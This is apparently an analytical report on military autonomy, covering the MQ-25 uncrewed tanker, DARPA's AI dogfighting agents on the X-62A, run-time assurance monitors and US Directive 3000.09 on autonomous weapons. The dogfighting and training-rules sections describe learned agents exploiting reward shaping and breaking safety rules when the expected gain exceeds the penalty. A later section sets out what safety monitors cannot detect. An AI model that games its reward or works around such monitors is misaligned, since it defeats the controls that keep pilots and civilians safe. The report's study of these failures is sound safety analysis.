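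The MQ-25 refuels other aircraft using the same underwing hose pod as a Super Hornet tanker. With a hose and drogue, the tanker only has to fly steadily while the fighter's pilot does the delicate steering, although Boeing advertises "autonomous aerial refueling". The crewed A330 with Airbus's automatic boom automates more of the refuelling itself than the MQ-25 does. Someone still has to decide who gets fuel, how much, and when to stop. A Super Hornet tanker's crew can make those decisions in flight, but for the MQ-25 they must be made at the control station or planned in advance.

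Landing is the hardest stage because the runway is short, moving and sometimes pitching. The Navy's Joint Precision Approach and Landing System (JPALS) combines satellite navigation with data from the ship so an aircraft can find its position relative to the deck. According to Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*, the MQ-25 will be tested with this system at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, along with flights in carrier-controlled airspace. People on the ship will still need a way to order the aircraft to go around, for instance if another aircraft is blocking the deck.

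In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet built by Northrop Grumman, set a precedent by landing itself twice on the aircraft carrier George H.W. Bush. On a further approach its software detected a fault in a navigation computer, and the aircraft diverted to an airfield ashore. Diverting was the right response, but it depended on having an airfield within reach.

### What T1 showed in 2021

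T1 first flew in 2019 and first refuelled another aircraft, a Super Hornet, in June 2021. It refuelled an E-2D Hawkeye, a propeller-driven radar aircraft, that August. The third aircraft it refuelled was an F-35C fighter, on 13 September, according to a photograph caption in Defense Daily's *Navy Pushes Back MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Timeline After Inspector General Warnings*.

These trials showed that pilots of three quite different aircraft could take fuel from an uncrewed tanker. The Navy later proposed using data from T1 to help decide whether to start production. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) objected in *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* because T1 differs from the Navy's aircraft in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network design. Boeing also flew T1 from its own ground station rather than the MD-5, and the test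 office did not observe the flights.

The objection is sound, but the T1 trials are still useful. The airflow that a receiving pilot has to handle behind the tanker depends largely on the tanker's outer shape and weight. New Atlas' *US Navy’s new robotic refueling drone completes first operational flight* gives T1 and the operational MQ-25 the same length and wingspan, so what pilots learned behind T1 probably carries over. The trials provide much less evidence about the control station, data links and software that the Navy will use.

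### The production design takes off

The first MQ-25A built to the Navy's design flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026 from MidAmerica St. Louis Airport in Illinois. It taxied, took off, followed a preloaded plan and landed by itself. Crews in two other aircraft flew along to observe it.

In July, Boeing announced a second flight, on which the aircraft raised and lowered its landing gear in the air for the first time. It carried new software meant to support flights in a wider range of conditions (Satam, 2026, *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight*).

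In the October test, operators controlled an MQ-25A from a station aboard a carrier, the USS Ronald Reagan, for the first time, according to Satam (2026), in *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Ship Operates Boeing MQ-25 From Afar In New Test* reports that the aircraft was thousands of miles from the ship. This was a useful test of the station and its long-distance connection, but it can't have tested the busy minutes around a landing, when the aircraft is close and the operators must coordinate with everyone else trying to land.

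Boeing moved the second MQ-25 airframe to final assembly only in late October (Satam, 2026, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*). Until it flies, one aircraft has to do all the flight testing, and a serious accident would halt testing.

### The order, the price and the date

The Navy approved production on 19 May 2026 (Lobeda, 2026, *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*). That was 24 days after the first flight. Under an earlier plan, the Navy would have had results from the first sea trials before it decided. In 2023 the Pentagon's Inspector General recommended that the Navy either wait for enough tests or update its assessment of the risk. Navy officials replied that they had updated the assessment and postponed the decision, but the Navy still approved production after a single two-hour flight of the real aircraft.

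On 14 September the Navy ordered the first three production aircraft for $562 million, according to its announcement in Seapower Magazine's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). The $552 million in the headline of C4ISRNET's *Boeing nets $552 million for new uncrewed refueling aircraft* (2026) looks like a mistake. The contract also pays for parts for three more aircraft, so the Navy is paying less than $187 million, a third of the total, for each of the first three.

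The programme covers 76 aircraft, nine of them for testing and development. The Pentagon puts the total cost at $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million per aircraft, including development and military construction. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) excludes military construction and puts the cost at $16.6 billion, or $218 million per aircraft. Because Boeing developed the aircraft for a fixed price, the Navy did not have access to data on what it costs to build, and GAO found that the Navy was still trying to get better figures.

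The Pentagon now expects first operations in 2029, four years later than planned. RTVI's *Беспилотный самолет-заправщик ВМС США совершил свой первый полет*, a Russian-language article relaying Defense One's reporting, gives the month as February. Officials told GAO that the first test aircraft was hard to build and some parts were hard to qualify. A machinists' strike at Boeing from August to November 2025 then delayed the test aircraft by an estimated seven months.

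The February 2029 date looks optimistic because the Navy doesn't expect its first production aircraft until that year. It also doesn't plan to finish cybersecurity testing until October 2028, which would leave about four months to fix a serious weakness found at the end. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy estimates flight tests will continue until the end of fiscal year 2029, in September. Military Times' *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract* (2026) gives 2026 as the end of flight tests, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that developmental testing will run into early 2028.

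Cybersecurity matters more for the MQ-25 than for the crewed Super Hornet. An intruder who got into the control station might be able to redirect the MQ-25, which has no pilot aboard to refuse the order.

### Flying behind a tanker with no crew

A receiver's pilot can cope with a tanker that flies steadily, but unexpected movements, such as a turn or a change of speed while the hose is connected, are dangerous. Before the KC-46 accident near Newfoundland, the tanker's pilot slowed down without telling the fighter's pilot. Software could cause the same problem if it started the next leg of its route, or responded to an engine fault, without accounting for the aircraft behind it. A sensible design would allow only gentle manoeuvres while a receiver is close, and would warn the receiver's pilot before any exception.

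If something looks wrong, the receiver's pilot can drop back without asking anyone. A radio call to the tanker is a weaker safeguard because the operator may be hundreds of kilometres away and has to hear the call, understand it and send a command over the data link. At a closing speed of one metre per second, the aircraft get five metres closer during a five-second delay. The pilot should therefore assume the tanker won't react in time.

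Removing the tanker's crew reduces the number of people at risk. Suppose a collision kills everyone on both aircraft. If a Super Hornet tanker and the fighter behind it each carry one person, switching to an uncrewed tanker lowers expected deaths as long as it makes a collision less than twice as likely. If the receiving aircraft is instead an E-2D with five people aboard, a collision would kill five people rather than six, so the risk of collision could rise by no more than 20% before expected deaths increased. The Navy might reasonably clear the MQ-25 to refuel fighters before clearing it to refuel the E-2D.

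### If the link fails near the ship

Remotely piloted aircraft usually follow a preset plan when they lose their command link, as the Reaper does. Neither Boeing's announcement of the first flight nor the Congressional Research Service's account describes the MQ-25's plan for a lost link. The aircraft can clearly fly a stored plan, so it should be able to stay in the air without new commands. Deciding what it should do in that situation is harder at sea than on land.

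One reason is that the carrier moves. At 30 knots, it is about 55 km from where it was an hour earlier. To find it, the aircraft needs either a separate signal from the ship, such as the one JPALS uses, or a prediction of the ship's course loaded before take-off. An enemy who can jam the command link may be able to jam the landing system too. The ship may also be keeping its radios silent to avoid detection.

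The sky near a carrier is also busy. Fighters wait their turn to land, some low on fuel, and controllers can't tell a tanker that has lost its link to get out of the way. Every pilot and controller must therefore know in advance what route and altitude the tanker will fly if that happens.

There are roughly four things it could do:

- **Circle until the link returns.** A tanker can do this for a long time, but it burns fuel that the fighters may need.
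- **Land by itself.** This works if the landing system still does. The ship must have the deck ready and some other way to stop the approach.
- **Fly to an airfield ashore.** This is the safest choice near a friendly coast and impossible in the middle of an ocean.
- **Come down in the sea, away from the ship.** The Navy loses a very expensive aircraft but nobody dies, provided that no fighter was counting on its fuel.

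A sensible script might try them in that order, with a limit on how long the aircraft circles. It would need an exception for a link that fails during refuelling. Turning for home at once is reasonable at other times, but during refuelling it could injure or kill the pilot of the receiving aircraft. The tanker should fly straight until that aircraft has disconnected and moved clear.

### The fighter that needs the fuel

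If an uncrewed tanker fails to arrive, a fighter relying on it can run out of fuel and its pilot can die. The risk depends on when the fighter planned to refuel.

In an illustrative case, a fighter can fly 1,000 nautical miles on full tanks, its target is 650 miles from the ship, and the tanker is 400 miles out. If the fighter refuels on the way out, it reaches the tanker with enough fuel for 600 miles and needs 400 to get home. If the tanker isn't there, the pilot turns back with 200 miles of fuel to spare, and the Navy loses only the mission.

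If the pilot plans to refuel on the way back, the fighter has fuel for only 100 more miles after flying 650 miles out and 250 back, and it is still 400 miles from the ship. Without a tanker, the pilot has to eject over the sea.

In this example, one refuelling on the way out is enough for the whole trip, since full tanks at 400 miles cover the remaining 900. But that leaves fuel for only another 100 miles, which a fighter can easily burn in a few minutes of combat, so pilots will sometimes need a tanker on the way home. They may also need one beside the carrier, where a pilot who keeps missing the arresting wires can run short of fuel within minutes.

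A spare tanker would guard against a failure, and a Super Hornet with a hose pod would be a better spare than a second MQ-25 because its pilot doesn't need a command link. If each tanker has a 2% chance of failing, both will fail once in 2,500 sorties, but only if the failures are independent. Failures of two MQ-25s aren't independent, because the aircraft run the same software and may use the same satellite link, so one bug or jammer could disable both. Keeping a Super Hornet ready reduces the benefit of buying the MQ-25, but it seems worth it for the first few years.

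### From tanker to scout, and perhaps to missile carrier

Besides refueling, GAO describes a surveillance role for the MQ-25, in which it identifies and reports targets on the sea's surface. New Atlas lists a turret with optical and infrared cameras among the aircraft's differences from T1.

Arming the MQ-25 would bring it closer to the Navy's original plan for a carrier drone that would carry out surveillance and strikes. The Navy chose a tanker instead in 2016, after the Pentagon and GAO had pressed it to narrow the programme. Boeing has since promoted a wider role, and in 2024 it displayed a model of the MQ-25 carrying LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that the programme is looking at expanded roles, and Navy officials have called the aircraft a "pathfinder" for a future air wing in which uncrewed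 aircraft could fly various missions. However, the Navy described the MQ-25 as a refuelling aircraft when it announced the September order, and mentioned no missiles for it.

An armed MQ-25 could launch missiles far from the carrier without risking a pilot, and the Navy will already have paid for the aircraft, its control station on the ship and the training of its operators. But each LRASM weighs more than a tonne, so two of them would probably displace about a third of the fuel that the aircraft is supposed to deliver. Fighters would also have to go back to refuelling other aircraft while the MQ-25 was away on a strike. Refuelling from a carrier is still unproven, so adding weapons now would mostly cause delay.

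Arming the MQ-25 with a missile would also subject it to rules that don't apply to a tanker. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, would require officials to establish what part the software plays in selecting and engaging targets. That is harder with LRASM, which uses its own sensors to find its target after launch. Lawyers would have to review the weapon, and airworthiness engineers would have to check that it separates safely from the wing. Even if an operator ordered every launch, officials would have to assess the aircraft and the missile together.

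The MQ-25's surveillance role raises part of this problem even when the aircraft carries no weapons. If it misidentifies a ferry as a warship and a fighter sinks the ferry, that error has contributed to killing civilians. International humanitarian law governs the attack regardless of which aircraft fired the missile, so the fighter's crew and their commander need to know how reliable the MQ-25's reports are.

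### Profile

| | MQ-25A as ordered | An armed version (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Control of flight | Software flies a route that people set; operators watch and can change it while the link works | The same |
| Control of the mission task | People plan the refuelling; the receiver's pilot makes the contact; cameras help people find ships | The same, with less fuel to give |
| Control of any weapon | None | An operator could order each launch; the missile may then find the target with its own sensors |
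| Worst credible failure | A collision that kills the receiver's crew, or the loss of fighters that run out of fuel | An attack on a civilian ship |
| Rules | Military airworthiness, airspace rules, permission to enter foreign territory; export controls if the US sells it abroad; humanitarian law where its reports guide an attack | The same, plus Directive 3000.09 and a legal review of the weapon |

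## The X-62A tests of AI pilots in air combat

An uncrewed tanker can follow a route loaded before take-off, but a fighter in a dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft, can't, because its next turn depends on what the opponent does. In 2019 DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution programme to develop software that could fly a dogfight. The software first flew simulated jets and then a real F-16 with pilots aboard.

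### Learning to dogfight in a simulator

The most capable programs were trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives data such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft and chooses how to move the controls. A simulator works out the result and returns a score. Over a huge number of fights, training adjusts the agent to choose moves that lead to high scores more often.

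DARPA tried the idea in a contest for eight teams, from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest and built practice opponents for it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes these opponents. The simplest flew straight and level. Others followed scripts, such as slowing down sharply when an enemy closed in from behind so that it would overshoot. The best learned by fighting saved copies of their earlier versions. Whenever a new version won often enough, the system added a copy as another opponent. It kept a mix of old versions so that they wouldn't learn to beat only one style of flying.

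Scoring is hard because a win or a loss at the end of a fight gives little indication of which moves mattered, so designers often add points along the way. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra points tend to reward unwanted behaviour. For example, an agent that gets points for staying behind its opponent might follow it without ever shooting. The laboratory mostly avoided this problem by starting its agents on easier tasks and gradually increasing the difficulty.

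In the final in August 2020, an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. If the two had been equally good, the agent would have had only a 1-in-32 chance of winning all five rounds, so it was very probably better than this pilot at this game.

But the simulated fight favoured the agent. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and felt no acceleration, although the organisers tried to give him the same information as the agent. Heron's agent won largely with head-on shots, which fighter pilots seldom use. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Collisions in the simulator endangered nobody, so the result was little evidence of whether anyone could safely fly near such an agent.

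### Into a real F-16

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones next, but saved a year or more by going straight to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from three companies and APL flew it at Edwards Air Force Base in California, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulator. Such differences matter a lot for a learned agent, because it may depend on some detail that the simulator gets slightly wrong.

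Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The agent flew defensively, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off at any time through a separate control. They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). This is encouraging, but the announcement doesn't give the number of dogfights or extend the claim to all 21 flights. The pilots were also a weaker safeguard in the nose-to-nose passes than elsewhere. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, which seems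 likely, they would have covered the last 610 metres in 1.1 seconds, so a pilot who waited until then to see whether the agent would turn away would have been too late.

The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat, given how the agency had structured the test. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the remark, but it is unclear whether he meant real or simulated flights.

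Kendall's explanation was that a very good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and software needs a microsecond, so "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose". This seems right if a human has to approve each turn, but it exaggerates the software's advantage, because an F-16 takes time to roll and build up a turn whether a pilot or software is flying it. The argument is also weaker for weapons, because a human can often decide whether an aircraft is an enemy well before a dogfight starts, when a few tenths of a second make no difference.

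Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Kendall flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. His flight showed that officials trusted the aircraft. It is harder to measure whether pilots trust it to the right degree, and DARPA studied this separately, using sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses in L-29 training jets.

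### Training rules and approval to fly

The X-62A's AI agents had to follow the kind of training rules that human pilots follow when they practise dogfighting, which include limits on how close they may come to each other and how low they may fly. The Pentagon says the team developed new ways to train and test agents for this, because formal methods for verifying AI weren't yet available. Its list of requirements covers collisions with the ground and other aircraft, the limits of the airframe, combat training rules, the zones in which a weapon may be used, and a clear line of fire.

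Engineers can train an agent to follow a rule by deducting points when it breaks the rule, but the agent may still break it when it can expect to gain more points than it loses. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and the penalty for coming too close to another aircraft is 10. The agent then gains on average by coming too close whenever this raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A penalty of 1,000 points would make violations rarer, but might also produce an agent that keeps far away and never fights. Neither penalty guarantees that the agent will follow the rule in a situation that didn't come up in training. Engineers therefore also need tests, and a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on what it learned.

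The safety pilots' ability to stop the AI was probably essential to getting approval. Kohler writes that machine learning had historically been off limits in flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The safety pilots provided that control on the X-62A.

New flight software also needs new airworthiness approval. For a learned agent, that approval has to cover retraining too, because retraining can change how the agent flies without changing the code.

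### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance automates part of the safety pilot's job. A simple version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as a roll or a harder turn.
2. A monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre that engineers have designed in advance, such as rolling level and pulling up. It checks whether the aircraft would stay within its limits all the way through.
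4. If it would, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If it wouldn't, the backup flies the aircraft until there is enough room to let the agent continue.

The monitor only has to calculate whether a safe escape maneuver is still possible, which requires no model of how the agent makes decisions. F-16s already have a system of this type for human pilots, who sometimes black out or become disoriented in hard turns. It tracks the terrain and the flight path, and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash.

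A sudden switch can throw the aircraft about and ruin whatever it was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler design on the X-62A, which mixes the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Here $u_{\text{pilot}}$ comes from the human or agent in control, and $\lambda$ rises from nearly 0, far from any limit, to 1 at the limit. If the pilot asks for 0.5 g, the backup asks for 3 g and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the aircraft gets $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2$ g. (A "g" is the ordinary force of gravity, so at 2 g a pilot feels twice as heavy as usual.)

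In September 2024, the system underwent 14 tests over five flights, with a human pilot in place of an AI agent. The pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, below a floor of 18,700 feet and through a virtual boundary. The system kept the aircraft within all three limits. But the force on the aircraft exceeded its set limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor used a simplified model of how the jet responds. The jet also bobbed up and down near the height limits while the pilot kept trying to cross them.

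A pilot who is trying to break the rules is a good stand-in for a badly behaved agent, though an agent might find weaknesses that no person would think of. The test is also little help in working out what protected the pilots in the 2023 dogfights. Singletary and colleagues believe theirs was the first controller of its kind on a full-size aeroplane, so the earlier flights presumably used something else. They also left avoiding other aircraft for future work, and collision is the main danger in a dogfight.

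### A worked recovery

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second, and the backup is a 5 g pull-up with the wings level. The usual approximation treats the pull-up as part of a circle. One g goes into holding the aircraft up, so 4 g are left to bend its path, and the height lost is

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2(1-\cos\theta)}{g(n-1)} = \frac{250^2 \times (1-0.866)}{9.81 \times 4} \approx 210 \text{ m}$$

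where $V$ is the speed, $\theta$ the dive angle, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ the pull-up in g. The simplified equations that Singletary and colleagues use for wings-level flight also give 210 metres, if the speed stays constant and the jet reaches 5 g at once.

A real jet takes time to reach 5 g. In this dive it loses 125 metres of height every second, so a half-second delay adds about 60 metres and brings the height needed for the pull-up to 270 metres. If the jet is 500 metres above the lowest permitted height and the agent commands one more second of diving to line up a shot, 375 metres will remain, so the monitor allows the command. If the agent repeats the command a second later, only 250 metres would remain, which is less than 270, so the backup pulls the jet up.

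If a human supervisor took two seconds to notice the problem and act, the jet would lose 250 metres of height before the pull-up began, which is a good reason to give this job to software. But the height needed for the pull-up depends on the assumed g limit and speed. The September 2024 tests limited the jet to 4 g, at which the same pull-up takes about 285 metres. The height also grows with the square of the speed, so a jet flying 20% faster needs 44% more.

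### What the monitor can't check

Accurate data matter as much as the manoeuvre. If the altitude reading is 100 metres too high, a monitor can allow a dive that the aircraft can't recover from.

Research on small drones with degraded satellite navigation suggests that changing the position data an agent receives can sometimes work better than overriding its commands. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two safety systems that estimated how large the position error might be. One blocked risky commands and produced no measurable improvement. It judged one step at a time, which interrupted avoidance manoeuvres that the agent had learned to carry out over several steps. The other system gave the agent worst-case positions without changing its commands, and reduced near-collisions by 90%.

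This result is awkward for run-time assurance because the better system relied on the agent responding sensibly to the corrected data, and the main reason to use a separate monitor is to avoid relying on the agent. The result may not carry over to a fighter pulling out of a dive, where a single well-understood manoeuvre is usually enough. It seems more relevant to avoiding another aircraft, which may be manoeuvring too. A related project at Turkish Aerospace, *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses learning for the recovery itself. That might produce better pull-ups, but it would make the safety system harder to verify.

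Even a perfect monitor of this kind wouldn't show that an agent chooses its targets well, because it compares measurable quantities, such as height and speed, with fixed limits. Some of the weapons rules that the Pentagon calls "ethical requirements" can be checked in a similar way. If the aircraft knows where everyone is, it mostly needs geometry to work out whether another aircraft is inside a weapon's permitted zone or a friendly jet is in the line of fire.

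Holding fire is a good backup if the aircraft ahead may be an airliner rather than a bomber, but no simple formula determines when the monitor should use it. The X-62A's agents didn't have to identify their target in the dogfights because the opponent was a known F-16 from the same test. An agent could attack the wrong aircraft while obeying every flight-safety limit, and the monitor would detect no fault in its flying.

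### Sensors, missiles and a test fleet

The early flights left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists the omissions as real sensors, hostile environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission beyond air-to-air combat.

In a later project called Have Remy, test pilot students flew the X-62A with agents that had learned to evade missiles, covering more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that the agents trained on billions of simulated missions in hours, and that engineers could also correct and test an agent within hours. Missile evasion suits such software because there is little time to react and the agent doesn't have to choose a target. The paper is the maker's own account, however, and it doesn't give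 the share of missiles that the agents evaded.

In April 2026 the agents began to use a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a crewed T-38 training jet, and an agent used the data to steer into position to attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of failed attempts. In earlier dogfights, human operators had locked onto the target while the agent flew. This time the agent did both, a test wing spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

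That moves a task close to the use of a weapon from the person to the software. The task still falls short of choosing a target, because people had arranged for the T-38 to be there. An agent can use the heat from a jet engine to find an aircraft, but the heat does not show whose aircraft it is.

In a parallel test that month, testers installed an outside company's agent and tried stricter rules to keep an aircraft within limits set by its users, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The X-62A is due to get a radar by the end of 2026 and to begin more elaborate tests in early 2027.

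The Air Force has only one X-62A, so it is also converting ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida under its VENOM programme. An added kit connects an AI agent to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, and the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. After ground tests and simulations going back to 2024, pilots made check flights in June 2026, and an agent flew one of the jets in July (DVIDS, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026).

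Because the core software is left alone, engineers don't have to requalify the whole aircraft for every new agent, and a pilot who takes over gets back a jet whose behaviour is well known. DARPA (2026) also plans to use the fleet to test fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, with people directing teams of uncrewed jets. The pilots will have more time than in a dogfight, but they will see their opponents only through sensors. One of DARPA's aims is to prepare software for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will have no safety pilot to operate the switch.

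### Profile

| | X-62A dogfights (2023) | X-62A intercepts (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Control of flight | An agent flies; pilots aboard watch and can switch it off | The same |
| Control of the mission task | The agent chooses the manoeuvres; people choose the opponent and, in early tests, lock onto it | The agent locks onto a jet that people have provided, and steers to intercept it |
| Control of any weapon | Simulated weapons only | No weapon fired; the agent only reaches a position to attack |
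| Worst credible failure | A mid-air collision that kills the crews of both jets | The same |
| Rules | Military airworthiness, airspace rules and combat training rules; weapons policy and humanitarian law if an armed aircraft uses the software | The same |

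## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The agents on the X-62A have fired only simulated weapons. If the Pentagon used similar software to fire real missiles, the main US policy governing it would be Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order, so it binds the department's own officials and forces, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

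The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and using weapons that choose their own targets, and senior officials have to approve many of them twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban such weapons, although news reports have often said it does.

### Only armed aircraft

The Department of Defense applies the directive to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, from design to use. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether physical or not, so it applies to a drone that jams radars as well as one that fires missiles.

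The directive does not cover "unarmed platforms, whether remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel", even if they are autonomous. It also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided bombs, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that isn't a weapon system.

The directive therefore covers a crewed fighter with an ordinary heat-seeking missile, but it would not cover a transport that flew 60 soldiers across an ocean with nobody at the controls. This fits the policy's aim of preventing "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders didn't intend to attack. Bad flight software can kill everyone on a transport, but airworthiness officials deal with that danger.

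The exclusion for unarmed aircraft works less well when the aircraft finds targets for others. The MQ-25 is exempt, but a mistaken report from one on surveillance could lead to the kind of attack the directive is meant to prevent.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...", who is always a person. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, so a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones. This matches common usage but can hide the fact that an offensive weapon of either kind needs the same approvals.

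A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to impact, provided the operator still decides what to attack.

Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided the people who fire them use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile may therefore fit the definition when a crew fires it at a lone ship in the open ocean but fit it poorly in a crowded strait.

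The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They meet the first definition because they can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. They also meet the second because the operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 statement by Anduril's chief executive.

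The directive mostly classifies a weapon by its modes. If any mode is intended to work autonomously, the weapon needs senior approval. If none is, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and commanders may not use or modify it in other ways without approval. The barrier between the two classes may then be a software setting and an order not to change it, and in a hurry it is much easier to change a setting than to add a missing sensor.

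### "Appropriate" human judgment

The central requirement is that these weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called the word flexible and said that the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

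The directive's requirement for human judgment means that people have to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they needn't control it by steering it or approving each shot. A commander could probably satisfy the requirement by studying an area, concluding that only enemy aircraft fly there, and sending a drone with permission to attack any aircraft it finds in the next half hour. That is far less human control than Penney and colleagues promised when they wrote that humans would consent to every use of weapons by an uncrewed wingman.

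There is a decent case for flexibility. A gun that defends a ship against a missile arriving in seconds can't wait for someone to press a button, whereas a drone circling over a town usually can. The trouble is that a standard loose enough to fit both is very hard to fail. The more concrete requirements around it seem more useful:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask a person before it continues.
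- The controls must show the operator what the system is doing, and which actions are the person's job and which are the machine's.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The limit on time and area matters most when an enemy jams the link, because operators can then no longer switch the weapon off. Suppose a commander lets one drone attack within 20 km of a point for 10 minutes, and lets another with identical software attack within 100 km for two hours. The second drone covers 25 times the area for 12 times as long, so if civilian aircraft are spread evenly, it has about 300 times as many chances to mistake one for an enemy. The directive sets no maximum for either time or area, so the protection it provides depends on who sets the limits.

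### What the tests have to show

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of the system interact. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which is meant to let them correct faults that appear in service.

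Changes made after a weapon passes its first operational tests also need checks. The directive describes software in terms of operating states and a "state transition matrix", which lists the states that can follow each state. A drone might go from searching to tracking, then to waiting for approval, then to attacking. An update that let it go straight from tracking to attacking would add no new state, but it would skip human approval. The Pentagon's operational test office decides whether such a change requires new operational tests of the whole system.

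The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Testers would also struggle to prove by firing missiles that a weapon rarely picks the wrong target. To be 95% confident that it errs in fewer than 0.1% of attacks, they would need about 3,000 attacks without a mistake. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation, but the X-62A's agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in the simulator.

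The directive doesn't give an acceptable error rate. It requires the department's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, and it specifies that minimising failure doesn't mean "never engaging targets". That is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether officials would accept one wrong attack in a hundred or one in a million.

### Two reviews, and the ways around them

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt goes through senior review twice:

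1. **Before formal development.** For a large programme, this means before the milestone at which the Pentagon commits to developing the weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within limits and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.
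2. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. Plans are no longer enough, and the reviewers check test results, operator training, a final legal review and a system for noticing when new conditions could make the weapon fail.

Research before formal development needs neither approval, and tests and exercises do not count as fielding. An armed successor to the X-62A could therefore fly many experiments before the reviewers saw it. A prototype that enters operational use does count as fielded, no matter how quickly the Pentagon bought it.

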